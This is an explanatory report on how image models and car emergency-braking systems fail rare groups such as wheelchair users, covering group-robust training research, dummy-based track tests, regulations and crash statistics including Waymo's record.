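### Training on the average

Training needs a number for how wrong each answer is, called the loss. A confident wrong answer has a high loss, and a confident right answer has a loss near zero. Standard training adjusts the network to minimise the average loss over all training examples. If a group makes up 0.1 percent of them, then

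average loss = 0.999 × loss on everyone else + 0.001 × loss on the group

The group has about a thousandth of the weight in the average loss. Suppose network A has a loss of 0.050 on everyone else and 2.0 on the group, while network B has 0.053 and 0.1. Network B is slightly worse for most people and far better for the group. But the average loss is about 0.052 for A and 0.053 for B, so standard training, which minimizes that average, selects A.

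Low weight does most harm when it combines with a problem in the data or the sensors. There are four common ones:

- Too few cases: the training images show a dozen wheelchair users and 100,000 people on foot.
- Poor labels: annotators leave some wheelchair users unmarked.
- A spurious correlate: a program learns to recognise chest drains instead of collapsed lungs.
- Features that are hard to sense: a person in dark clothes at night barely shows up in the camera image.

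Giving the group more weight may help with the first and third problems. But it also makes the network fit any wrong labels more closely, and it can't restore detail that the camera didn't record.

### Minimising the largest group loss

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, trained networks to minimise the loss on whichever group has the highest loss:

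minimise max(L₁, L₂, …, Lₖ)

Here L₁ to Lₖ are the average losses on the k groups. Researchers had used this objective, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), for other kinds of model. This study made it work for large image networks and led to most of the later research. The training program keeps a weight for each group and, after each step, raises the weights of groups with high losses so that the network learns more from them. Training requires a group label for every image, but the finished network doesn't use these labels.

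To test the method, the researchers built a dataset called Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto pictures of land or water. The network had to classify each bird as a landbird or a waterbird. The table shows the 4,795 training images.

| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

A program that used only the background would classify about 95 percent of these images correctly. It would get every waterbird on land wrong, but they make up only 1.2 percent of the total.

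The next table gives accuracy on new images. The average uses the same mix of groups as the training set.

| Training settings | Standard: average | Standard: worst group | Group DRO: average | Group DRO: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 97.3% | 60.0% | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 95.7% | 21.3% | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| Stopping after one pass through the images | 93.8% | 6.7% | 93.2% | 86.0% |
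| Best found in a wider search | 97.0% | 63.7% | 93.5% | 91.4% |

With default settings, group DRO helped only partly on Waterbirds. It didn't help at all on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits in which the network had to say whether someone was blond, and worst-group accuracy was 41.1 percent with or without it. This happened because a large network can memorise its training images. Once it gets all of them right, even the largest group loss is near zero, so training has almost nothing left to reduce, and the failures appear only on new images.

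Regularisation, which limits how closely a network can fit its training images, prevents this. Sagawa and colleagues either penalised large weights up to 10,000 times as strongly as usual or stopped training early. The network could then no longer fit every image, so the training objective determined which groups it fitted well. Under the strong penalty, standard training got only 36 percent of the worst group's training images right, compared with 97.5 percent for group DRO. On the portraits, worst-group accuracy on new images was 37.8 percent with standard training and 86.7 percent with group DRO.

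Group DRO improved accuracy on the worst group but lowered average accuracy. In 10,000 images with the same mix of groups as the training set, the best standard network makes about 300 mistakes and the best group DRO network about 650. About 117 of those images show waterbirds on land. If this group is the standard network's worst, group DRO reduces the mistakes on it from about 42 to 10 or fewer but adds at least 380 on the other images, or about twelve for each mistake it avoids.

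However, that calculation depends on the mix of groups. If all four groups were equally common, the standard network's average could be at most (63.7 + 3 × 100) / 4 = 90.9 percent, even with no mistakes on the other three. The group DRO network's average would be at least 91.4 percent, since no group scores lower than that. Ignoring the background lowers average accuracy only in the training mix, because the background doesn't help identify the bird when the groups are equally common.

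### Rebalancing and last-layer retraining

Much simpler methods do nearly as well. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, tried showing the network each group equally often and, separately, discarding images until every group was as small as the smallest. On Waterbirds, the second method keeps 56 images from each of the four groups, 224 in total, and discards more than 95 percent of the data. The table gives worst-group accuracy. The last column also includes two text datasets.

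| Method | Waterbirds | Portraits | Mean of four datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 85.5% | 79.7% | 73.5% |
| Showing groups equally often | 87.6% | 84.3% | 78.4% |
| Discarding images | 89.1% | 85.6% | 78.8% |
| Group DRO | 87.1% | 86.9% | 80.5% |

Standard training does far better here than in the 2019 study, probably because the researchers searched more widely for good settings. They chose the settings by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels. When they chose by average accuracy instead, the mean fell by 15.6 points for standard training and 14.9 for group DRO. A developer who can get only a few group labels should therefore use them for validation rather than training.

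Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that two networks with poor worst-group scores on Waterbirds had learned to recognise the birds but gave the background too much influence on the answer. A standard network scored 73.8 percent on its worst group, but 93.7 percent when the researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. Even a network that had never seen a bird on the "wrong" background improved from 38.4 to 94 percent.

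The last layer of a network combines the features found by the earlier layers into an answer. The researchers discarded this layer and trained a new one on a small set of images in which every group was the same size. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9 to 92.9 percent, and average accuracy fell from 98.1 to 94.2 percent. On the portraits, worst-group accuracy rose from 46.9 to 88.3 percent.

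This remedy works only if the earlier layers have learned the right features. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) tested it on medical images and found that it can help the worst group, but that the network can still be misled by spurious correlations. A detector trained on hardly any images of wheelchairs may have no wheelchair features for a new last layer to use.

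### Gains that depend on the cause

Group DRO succeeded on Waterbirds, but *Focus on the Common Good* (2021) reports several datasets where it did much worse than standard training for minority groups.

The broadest comparison, *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), helps to explain why. It trained more than 10,000 models, using 20 methods on 12 datasets of photographs, chest X-rays and text. It also tested rebalancing the final classifying layer and the earlier layers separately. The table groups the results by the main problem in the data and shows how much rebalancing the final layer improved worst-group accuracy over standard training.

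| Main problem in the training data | Improvement |
|---|---|
| A spurious correlate | +8.1 |
| A rare answer, such as an uncommon disease | +11.9 |
| A rare kind of case that shares its answer with common ones | 0.0 |
| A kind of case that is missing altogether | −0.4 |

Wheelchair users in driving images mostly belong in the last two rows, because they have the same label, "person", as everyone on foot, and some kinds of wheelchair never appear in training. Rebalancing the earlier layers gave a small gain of 1.1 in the third row and none in the fourth. The methods that did well on Waterbirds are therefore weakest in the situation most like the wheelchair problem. New images are a more direct remedy, and adding real photographs of wheelchair users raised a detector's score on that group.

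Yang and colleagues also looked for a way to choose a good model without any group labels. Stopping training when overall accuracy peaked left worst-group accuracy an average of 15.0 points below what the best possible stopping point would have achieved. Stopping when accuracy peaked on the class with the lowest accuracy reduced that gap to 1.8 points. This method wouldn't protect wheelchair users if the only class that covers them is "person", because the many people on foot would largely determine that class's accuracy too.

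Worst-group accuracy can also mislead. In the datasets examined, models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower precision on the class they predicted least precisely. Lowering a detector's confidence threshold involves the same trade-off.

### Larger pretrained models

Most networks now start from a model that someone else has trained on a very large collection of images. More pretraining data seems to help. Yang and colleagues found consistent gains in accuracy on the worst-performing group when they moved to larger and more varied collections. Making the model larger helps less reliably.

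Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 public models that match images with text, with between 63 million and 3.6 billion parameters. Without training the models further, they gave each one several descriptions, such as "a photo of a jeep car", and counted the best match as its answer. They used three datasets: ImageNet for overall accuracy, the celebrity portraits, and UrbanCars. UrbanCars shows city and country types of car with two misleading clues, a city or country background and a nearby object such as a traffic light or a cow.

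| | Overall accuracy, ImageNet | Worst group, portraits | Worst group, UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with model size | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Rank correlation with amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Mean change with a larger version of the same model | +2.6 points | −0.6 points | −4.2 points |

A rank correlation of 1 would mean that larger models always score higher, and 0 would mean no tendency either way. Model size predicts overall accuracy well but barely predicts worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars. Three models with ImageNet accuracies of 83 to 85 percent had worst-group accuracies of 86.4, 73.6 and 31.2 percent on UrbanCars, where guessing would give about 50 percent.

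Size seems to be unreliable rather than harmful. Of the 26 comparisons, 12 went up and 13 went down, and the average drop of 4.2 points comes from a few very large falls, such as one from 82.4 to 34.4 percent.

Sarridis and colleagues recommend carefully selected training data instead. In their tests, models trained on one selected collection averaged 78.7 percent on the worst UrbanCars group, while models trained on an unfiltered collection of similar size averaged 54.1 percent. The researchers attribute the whole gap to selection, but their other results make that doubtful. Models trained on another selected collection of about the same size averaged only 49.7 percent. In a closer comparison, models trained on filtered and unfiltered collections of a billion images from the same source averaged 62.0 percent on UrbanCars in both cases, although those trained on the filtered collection did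 much better on the portraits.

*Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) also found large gaps with modern models. It trained only a last layer on features from four pretrained networks, using Waterbirds and the portraits. Worst-group accuracy ranged from 20 to 84 percent with standard training, while methods designed to help the worst group averaged between 63 and 95 percent. In *A²* (2026), a small network picked a part of each image, and a much larger one analysed only that part. On three of five benchmarks, this gave better worst-group accuracy than showing the large network the full image, presumably because cropping removes misleading background.

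Scale alone has therefore not closed worst-group gaps in the public models tested so far. This may not hold for the largest commercial models, because the 194-model study included none of them. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) offers a way to test such models. It takes questions that large models got wrong in existing benchmarks and, for each one, generates ten images with the suspected misleading feature and ten without. It keeps a question if at least one model's accuracy differs by 30 percent or more between the two sets. Because it selects questions for their large gaps, it can show that models rely on spurious correlates but not how often they do.

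### Levelling down

A gap between two groups also narrows if the better-served group gets worse, which philosophers and lawyers call levelling down. The table shows four hypothetical detectors.

| Detector | Adults missed | Children missed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5% | 25% | 20 points |
| A | 8% | 15% | 7 points |
| B | 25% | 28% | 3 points |
| C | 4% | 20% | 16 points |

Someone who judged only by the gap would choose B, which is worse than the original for both groups. A is the best for children but worse than the original for adults, and C is better than the original for both groups.

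In *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (2022), Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues tested existing fairness methods on celebrity portraits, with sex as the group. Every method lowered accuracy for both the worse-served and the better-served group. Memorisation is part of the explanation. A network that gets every training image right already performs equally well for both groups on those images, so a rule requiring equal performance has nothing to correct there. The rule can still narrow the gap on new images by making the network less accurate overall.

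*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) argues that when developers require equal results across groups and then pick the most accurate model that meets the requirement, they often end up with one deliberately made worse for the better-served group. Judging models by the worst group's error rate, as Zietlow and colleagues recommend, removes this incentive, because making a model worse for the better-served group does not improve its score.

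The researchers also tried to improve the network's performance on the worst group by giving it more varied pictures. A second program generated new faces by blending similar ones from the dataset. The table gives average results over 32 features, such as whether someone wears glasses. In the second comparison, the program added pictures of whichever group the network was doing worst on at the time.

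| Groups and training set | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Men and women, 10,000 images | 89.4% to 89.6% | 85.7% to 85.9% |
| Men and women, with and without the feature, 160,000 images | 87.4% to 85.8% | 61.7% to 68.1% |

In the first row, no group had to lose accuracy, although the gains are tiny. The second row shows a trade-off, some of which is hard to avoid, because a network that predicts "glasses" more readily does better on people with glasses and worse on people without them.

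These results suggest that a trade-off between groups of people isn't inevitable. Giving darker-skinned pedestrians more weight in training also raised a detector's scores for both skin-tone groups. But a developer who can't get more data or a better network may still face one, as the Waterbirds results show. Retraining on wheelchair images likewise lowered a detector's score for people without mobility aids.

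### One predictor for many overlapping groups

Tosh and Hsu prove that, under certain conditions, a single predictor can serve many overlapping groups almost as well as a specialist for each. Start with H candidate predictors and G groups. For each group, the benchmark is the candidate with the lowest expected loss on that group. Their algorithm produces a predictor f that, with high probability, satisfies the following for every group g at once:

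loss of f on g ≤ loss of the best candidate for g + C × √(log(H × G) / n)

Here n is the number of training examples from group g, and C is a constant. Adding groups weakens the guarantee only slightly, because the number of groups is inside the logarithm, but the guarantee is weak for groups with few examples. With 1,000 candidates, 100 groups and C set to 1 for illustration, the extra loss could be as high as 0.38 for a group with 80 examples and 0.02 for one with 30,000, on a scale from 0 to 1.

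A simpler algorithm, with a weaker guarantee, shows how this is possible. It builds a list of rules, such as "if the picture was taken at night, use predictor 7; otherwise, if it shows rain, use predictor 3; otherwise, use predictor 1". When another predictor does clearly better on some group, the algorithm adds a new rule to the top of the list. The list may do better than any single predictor because it can switch between them.

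The proof requires the examples to be independent and to come from the conditions in which the model will be used. It also requires a limited variety of candidates and groups. The benchmark is the best candidate, so if every candidate misses wheelchair users, a model that matches it can miss them too.

The groups must also depend only on the input. A car could apply a rule for night driving but not one for wheelchair users, because it can't identify wheelchair users in advance. The same condition excludes the worst group in Waterbirds, since identifying "waterbirds on land" requires knowing the correct label. The theorem could cover all pictures with a land background, but 98.4 percent of those in the training set show landbirds. A program that called every bird on land a landbird would satisfy a fairly tight guarantee for land-background pictures and still misclassify every waterbird in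 them.

### From classifying pictures to detecting people

Nearly all these experiments use image classification with groups that researchers defined in advance. Researchers still test new methods on much the same datasets. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) and *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) both use Waterbirds and the celebrity portraits. A method can greatly reduce a classifier's reliance on artificial backgrounds without helping a detector recognise an unfamiliar wheelchair.

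The methods can tolerate some mistakes in how the groups are defined. Sagawa and colleagues repeated the portrait experiment with "wearing lipstick" in place of sex and added four irrelevant features, which made 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy was 78.9 percent, compared with 86.7 percent with the correct groups and 37.8 percent with standard training. However, lipstick is closely correlated with sex in these portraits, and a group that nobody suspects may have no such correlate among the recorded features.

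The rare groups are also fairly large compared with those in street images. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2 percent of the Waterbirds training set, about 150 times the wheelchair users' share in the hypothetical test of a million pedestrians. The validation set has as many waterbirds on land as on water, which makes good settings much easier to find, but few developers have a street dataset with as many wheelchair users as people on foot.

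A classifier is always given an image with an object to label, but a detector has to find people in a crowded scene and can miss someone by drawing no box around them. Neither average nor worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds measures these missed detections, which are the failures that matter most to pedestrians.

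## Track tests of production cars with dummies

Automatic emergency braking brings pedestrian detection into ordinary cars. Software uses a camera, a radar or both to look for people ahead, warns the driver of a likely collision, and brakes if necessary. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American car insurers, reports in *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) that nearly all new vehicles up to 10,000 pounds sold in the United States now have some form of automatic emergency braking.

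In a track test, a car drives towards a dummy, and testers record whether it stops in time. To avoid the dummy, the car has to detect it, predict that their paths will cross, start braking, and stop in the distance that remains. At 25 mph (40 km/h), braking hard on a dry road takes about 7 metres. If the car starts braking only 5 metres from the dummy, it hits the dummy despite having detected it. Track tests therefore measure the risk to pedestrians more directly than miss rates on photographs do, but a collision alone doesn't show which step failed.

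### Reflective strips at night

IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) describes tests of three 2023 car models at 25 mph. An adult dummy crossed the car's path in one of four outfits: black clothes, a reflective jacket with black trousers, black clothes with reflective strips on the limbs and joints, or white clothes. The strips formed a pattern similar to that on road workers' outfits. The crossing had no lighting, 10 lux, or the 20 lux that the US government recommends. The table shows how much the cars slowed on average with low-beam headlights, where 100 percent is a complete stop.

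| Car and road lighting | Black | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V, none | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V, 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Honda CR-V, 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda CX-5, none | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| Mazda CX-5, 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| Mazda CX-5, 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |
| Subaru Forester, none | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
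| Subaru Forester, 10 lux | 100% | 100% | 82% | 100% |
| Subaru Forester, 20 lux | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The CR-V hit the dummy in 84 percent of runs and the CX-5 in 88 percent, while the Forester avoided it in all but one. Neither the CR-V nor the CX-5 slowed at all for a dummy wearing reflective strips, under any lighting. This is a systematic failure in cars on sale, and it affects people who wear the strips to be seen. Averaging also hides this failure, since the CX-5 slowed by about 35 percent on average over its twelve combinations of clothing and light.

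The CR-V had earned an "advanced" rating, one step below the best, in an earlier IIHS night test whose dummies wore black shirts and blue trousers. Clothing doesn't explain the whole contrast, because the CR-V with low beams on an unlit road didn't slow for the black outfit either. With high beams it slowed by 40 percent and hit the dummy at 15 mph. Buyers could not tell from the rating that the car might not brake for a road worker.

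The cause is unclear. David Kidd, who ran the study, thinks the moving strips "probably confounded" the sensors. The two cars may also have failed for different reasons. On an unlit road, the CX-5 slowed more for the reflective jacket than for black clothes, so reflection alone doesn't seem to be its problem. The CR-V did not respond to either reflective outfit. The announcement includes no response from Honda or Mazda.

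Some of the numbers come from very few runs. The Forester collided only once, in the test with the strips at 10 lux, after slowing by more than 80 percent. The published average for that combination is 82 percent, which must come from a single run, because a full stop in a second run would have raised it above 90 percent. With so few runs, smaller differences are hard to interpret, such as the CR-V doing better in white clothes at 10 lux than at 20. An average of 62 percent could mean that the car always slowed by about that much, or that it stopped in some runs and barely braked in others.

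### A 27 percent average

*Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes — but not in the dark* (IIHS, 2022) describes Jessica Cicchino's study of nearly 1,500 police-reported crashes involving 2017 to 2020 models. She compared identical vehicles with and without emergency braking, accounting for headlight quality and drivers' age and sex. Vehicles with the system had 27 percent fewer crashes with pedestrians and 30 percent fewer in which someone was injured. The records for nearly 650 crashes were detailed enough to compare results under different conditions.

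| Conditions | Reduction in the odds of a pedestrian crash |
|---|---|
| Daylight | 32% |
| Dawn, dusk or night, with artificial light | 33% |
| Night, no artificial light | none |
| Speed limit 25 mph or less | 32% |
| Speed limit 30–35 mph | 34% |
| Speed limit 50 mph or more | none |
| Vehicle turning | none |

The overall figure depends on the share of crashes that happen in each condition. If about four-fifths of crashes happen where there is light, and the system prevents a third of those but none of the rest, it will prevent 27 percent overall. But three-quarters of fatal pedestrian crashes happen at night. If half of all deaths occurred on unlit roads, the system would prevent only about 16 percent of deaths, even if its effect in each condition stayed the same.

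With only 650 crashes split several ways, the study could have missed a modest benefit in the dark. But cars also did worse in the dark in track tests. IIHS ran its daytime test on eight small SUVs in complete darkness. The performance of seven generally fell from "superior" to "advanced" with high beams and to "basic" with low beams. The eighth, a Volkswagen Taos that used only radar, did about as well in the dark as in daylight, but it was the worst of the eight by day.

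### High-visibility clothing

In 2025, the American Automobile Association (AAA) tested four cars, all newer versions of models it had tested before, according to 105.9 The Brew's *AAA Tests Automatic Braking Technology* (2025). AAA's *Full Report* (2025) describes tests of 2024 and 2025 models at 25 mph, with an adult dummy crossing at a right angle by day and at night. The dummy wore either ordinary clothing or an ANSI Class 3 outfit, the most visible class of American work clothing.

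In its fact sheet, AAA (2025) reports that the cars avoided 60 percent of collisions at night, compared with none in 2019. In daylight, they avoided 95 percent of collisions when the dummy wore high-visibility clothing. At night, the effect of that clothing ranged from better avoidance to "complete loss of detection". The average over the four cars could therefore stay the same even if one car stopped braking for roadside workers.

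Streetsblog USA's *‘Embarrassment’: Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Still Flawed at Night* names the 2024 Honda Accord as a model that did worse with the clothing. It also reports that, in six night runs per car, the Toyota Camry avoided the most collisions and the Chevrolet Malibu the fewest. A car that avoided the dummy in all six runs could still have a true failure rate of up to 39 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

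The improvement since 2019 is too large to be due to chance, but 60 percent is only a rough estimate of how well new cars perform. If all four cars made six runs each, 60 percent is about 14 or 15 of 24 runs. The test conditions were also fairly easy, while more than 80 percent of American pedestrian deaths between 2018 and 2022 happened on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or more.

### The official dummies

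Two sets of official tests now influence how carmakers develop these systems. eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* is a federal safety standard that a car must meet to be sold in the US. Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026) describes the tests for Europe's best-known safety ratings, which are voluntary. The table lists the pedestrian tests and the car's speed in each.

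| Pedestrian | US Standard 127 | Euro NCAP |
|---|---|---|
| Adult walking across from the near side | 10–60 km/h, day and night | 10–60 km/h, day and night |
| Adult running across from the far side | 10–60 km/h, day | 10–60 km/h, day and night |
| Child coming out from behind parked cars | 10–50 km/h, day | 10–60 km/h, day and night |
| Adult walking along the road ahead | 10–65 km/h, day and night | 10–80 km/h, day and night |
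| Adult standing in the road | 10–55 km/h, day and night | not tested |
| Adult crossing as the car turns | not tested | 10–25 km/h, day |
| Wheelchair user | not tested | not tested |

In Euro NCAP's test with a pedestrian dummy walking along the road, a warning to the driver is enough at the highest speeds. Euro NCAP also uses dummies on a bicycle and a motorcycle. IIHS describes an adult and a child dummy for its ratings, which now emphasise performance at night. IIHS does not mention a wheelchair user.

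Standard 127 also has a general requirement that the car brake when a collision with "a pedestrian" is imminent. Its definitions don't say who counts as a pedestrian, so the requirement may well cover someone in a wheelchair. But the tests use only an adult and a child mannequin, both on their feet, so a car could pass them all and still fail to brake for wheelchair users.

Euro NCAP comes closer to testing for variety, because part of the score is for "robustness", meaning that the system still works when conditions differ from the basic test. Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) lists such variations for the laboratory. The dummy may start closer to the car's path, walk past bins, bollards or parked bicycles, or cross in front of another car's headlights. None of the variations changes the crossing dummy's clothes or replaces the dummy with another kind of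 pedestrian.

Two other robustness categories do cover different people. "Type" means a different kind of road user, such as someone on a powered standing scooter instead of a bicycle. "Appearance" means a different colour, shape or accessory. Neither has a laboratory test. Carmakers provide evidence from real driving and tick a box on a form from Euro NCAP (2026) if the system can detect and classify such pedestrians "with high availability". The form has one box for type and one for appearance, so a tick doesn't show whether the evidence included any wheelchair users.

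The reward is also small. Pedestrian tests are worth 10 points, of which 1 is for robustness. Each test's robustness points are divided equally among the categories that apply to it. Type and appearance together are therefore worth about 0.23 points, so a carmaker that claimed neither could still earn almost 98 percent of the pedestrian score.

### Tuning for the test

If a test always uses the same dummy, a system can end up performing well only on that test. For example, software might give the official dummy a confidence score of 0.9 and a road worker in reflective strips 0.6. With a threshold of 0.5, the car brakes for both. If drivers complain about needless braking and engineers raise the threshold to 0.8, the car still passes every official test but no longer brakes for the worker. Engineers who check only the official dummy won't notice.

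This can happen without anyone cheating, because engineers keep changes that improve the test result or don't affect it, and they don't measure how those changes affect people the dummy doesn't represent. Greg Brannon, AAA's director of automotive research, told Streetsblog USA that carmakers have become better at passing the standards, but "you go outside of those standards, and the performance is less effective".

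The history of the American ratings fits this account. In 2019, IIHS made a good result in its daytime pedestrian test a condition for its safety awards. At that time, three in five of the vehicles it tested offered pedestrian braking, and one in five earned the top rating. Nearly nine in ten 2021 models offered it, and nearly half of the systems tested earned the top rating. But the crash study found no benefit on unlit roads for 2017 to 2020 models. After IIHS introduced night ratings, AAA's results at night also improved greatly.

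This evidence doesn't prove that engineers built systems that work only on the test. Cameras work worse in the dark whatever engineers aim for, and AAA attributes the improvement to better sensors and software. The Forester is also a counterexample, since it earned the top night rating with the usual dummies and still stopped for a dummy in nearly every outfit. Engineers facing a fixed test therefore don't have to build a system that works only on that test, but the test does little to reveal such a system if they do.

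One remedy is to make the test less predictable. Euro NCAP asks carmakers to predict the result for every combination of speed and impact point, then checks a few at random. Standard 127 also lets testers pick any speed within a range. Carmakers then have difficulty tuning a system for one speed, but they can still tune it for one dummy. Choosing the dummy's clothing and mobility aid at random from a long list would extend this idea to groups of people. AAA's researchers want a smaller change, with more night tests and high-visibility clothing in the US government's ratings.

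Those ratings have been slow to include pedestrians. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, planned to add pedestrian braking for 2026 models, but postponed it to the 2027 model year after carmakers said the agency had not published all the test procedures they needed (Shepardson, 2025).

### The carmakers' objections

Standard 127 is due to apply to most new cars from September 2029. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the date to September 2031. Its *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* explains that 2025 models still have trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. The 2029 date stands until NHTSA adopts the change, and the public has 60 days to comment, although the headline makes the delay sound final. Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency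 Braking Tech in New Cars*, quotes a road safety group that calls the delay unnecessary and dangerous.

Carmakers had already challenged the standard in court, and the case is now on hold. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) quotes John Bozzella, president of the carmakers' trade association, who said the rule "will endlessly – and unnecessarily – frustrate drivers" and make cars more expensive without really improving safety. The claim about safety is hard to accept, given the crashes that existing systems already prevent. NHTSA had estimated that the standard would save at least 360 lives a year.

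The complaint about frustrated drivers is stronger if it refers to false alarms. Standard 127 tests for them in only two situations, when the car drives over a steel plate and when it drives between two parked cars. The published IIHS results don't include false alarms, so they can't show whether the Forester did better because it detects people better or because it brakes more readily.

All of these cars have a driver who is supposed to brake first. Driverless cars don't, and they come under separate safety standards. Many of them also carry laser scanners, which don't need light from headlamps or streetlights. A driverless car might therefore stop for a dummy in reflective strips when a CR-V doesn't, but only a test of that car could show this.

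## What crash records of vehicles on the road can show

Crash records cover everyone on the street, including people whom no test dummy represents, and driverless cars have now driven enough miles to have their own record. We need to know how often human drivers kill or injure wheelchair users before we can use that record to judge how safe driverless cars are for them. Official statistics are a poor guide because they often don't record that a victim was using a wheelchair.

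### Wheelchair users killed by human drivers

The US government keeps a database of every fatal crash on a public road, based on police reports. Kraemer and Benton (2015), in *Disparities in road crash mortality among pedestrians using wheelchairs in the USA*, suspected that it missed many wheelchair users. They searched the database and newspaper articles for pedestrians in wheelchairs who died in crashes from 2006 to 2012. They found 185 deaths in the database and 107 in the articles, but only 37 deaths were in both.

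The size of the overlap shows roughly how many deaths both lists missed. The federal list had 37 of the 107 deaths in the newspapers, or 35 percent. If it also had 35 percent of all such deaths, the total was 185 × 107 / 37, or about 535. Kraemer and Benton used a version of this formula with a correction for small samples:

(185 + 1) × (107 + 1) / (37 + 1) − 1 ≈ 528

The 95 percent interval runs from 409 to 647 deaths. The estimate assumes that the two lists are independent. If reporters learned of some deaths from the police, the overlap is too large and the estimate too low. Kraemer and Benton also left out articles that called the device a "scooter", which lowers the estimate further.

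Of the 70 deaths that were only on the newspaper list, 67 turned out to be in the federal database, recorded as pedestrian deaths because the police had not reported the wheelchair. NHTSA acknowledges that such omissions may make its figures too low, since police reports differ from place to place. Streetsblog California's *Disabled People Are Dying in America's Crosswalks*, an opinion article by a blind writer, says that police don't have to note a disability. It also complains that official records put wheelchairs in the same category as bicycles and scooters, much as some driving datasets label wheelchair users as riders.

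The table shows deaths per 100,000 people per year.

| Group | Wheelchair users | Whole population |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 3.95 | 2.15 |
| Women | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| Aged 30–49 | 3.10 | 1.63 |
| Aged 50–64 | 2.60 | 1.89 |
| Aged 65 and over | 1.85 | 2.42 |
| Everyone | 2.07 | 1.52 |

Wheelchair users died at a rate 36 percent above that of the whole population, though the true excess could plausibly be from about 5 to 67 percent. This average hides a large difference between men and women. The rate for men who use wheelchairs was 84 percent above the rate for all men. Women who use wheelchairs had a slightly lower rate than all women, but that small difference may be due to chance.

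These rates are per person, not per journey, so if wheelchair users cross fewer roads than other people, their extra risk per crossing is higher than 36 percent.

Human drivers also seem to miss wheelchair users. In 146 of the 191 fatal crashes where the records show what the driver did, the driver neither braked nor swerved. About half of all the crashes happened in daylight. A driverless car could therefore fail to detect some wheelchair users and still kill fewer of them than human drivers do.

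### Waymo's record

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, publishes its mileage and crashes. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The table compares the number of injury crashes with the number Waymo would expect human drivers to have over the same distance in the same areas.

| Crashes with injuries | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
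|---|---|---|---|
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% |
| All crashes | about 1,023 | about 182 | 82% |

Seven pedestrian crashes is a small number, but chance can't explain how far it falls below the expected number. The 95 percent interval around 7 runs from about 3 to 14, so if the expected number is right, the reduction is at least 84 percent.

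Critics dispute the number of crashes expected of human drivers and the choice of comparison group. About a third of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so Waymo raises the expected number. Without that adjustment, it would be about 63 pedestrian crashes, and the reduction would still be 89 percent.

The comparison group includes drunk and distracted drivers and people in old cars. Waymo replies that it wants to measure the change from current driving, and that nobody publishes the mileage of sober drivers or human taxi drivers. The age of the cars doesn't seem to explain much of the gap. A study that the insurer Swiss Re did with Waymo found that Waymo's cars had 92 percent fewer injury claims than all human-driven cars and 90 percent fewer than the newest human-driven cars.

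In The Verge Today's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries*, Cathy Chase, the president of a safety group, objects that Waymo's cars sometimes drive empty, which lowers the injury rate because nobody is inside to be hurt. Waymo concedes that this explains part of the benefit. The objection hardly affects the pedestrian figures, since pedestrians are outside the car.

An independent study by IIHS broadly supports Waymo. It found 81 percent fewer injury crashes per mile than for human drivers, and 68 percent fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police, according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot*. To make the records comparable, the researchers discarded about a quarter of the reported driverless crashes because they were duplicates, happened off public roads or were too minor. They could study only Waymo because other companies don't publish the mileage needed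 to calculate their crash rates.

The 68 percent figure is an average over four cities. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) gives reductions of 76 percent in Phoenix, 71 percent in Los Angeles and only 35 percent in San Francisco. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate in Austin was higher than that of human drivers. The study covered about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024. Waymo's own figures up to June 2026 show 84 percent fewer injury crashes in Austin. Both Austin results may be correct, because they cover different periods and different kinds of crash.

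### How many deaths to expect

Waymo doesn't report deaths separately for any group, because its cars haven't driven far enough for a meaningful comparison. A comparison for a small group such as wheelchair users would require much more driving.

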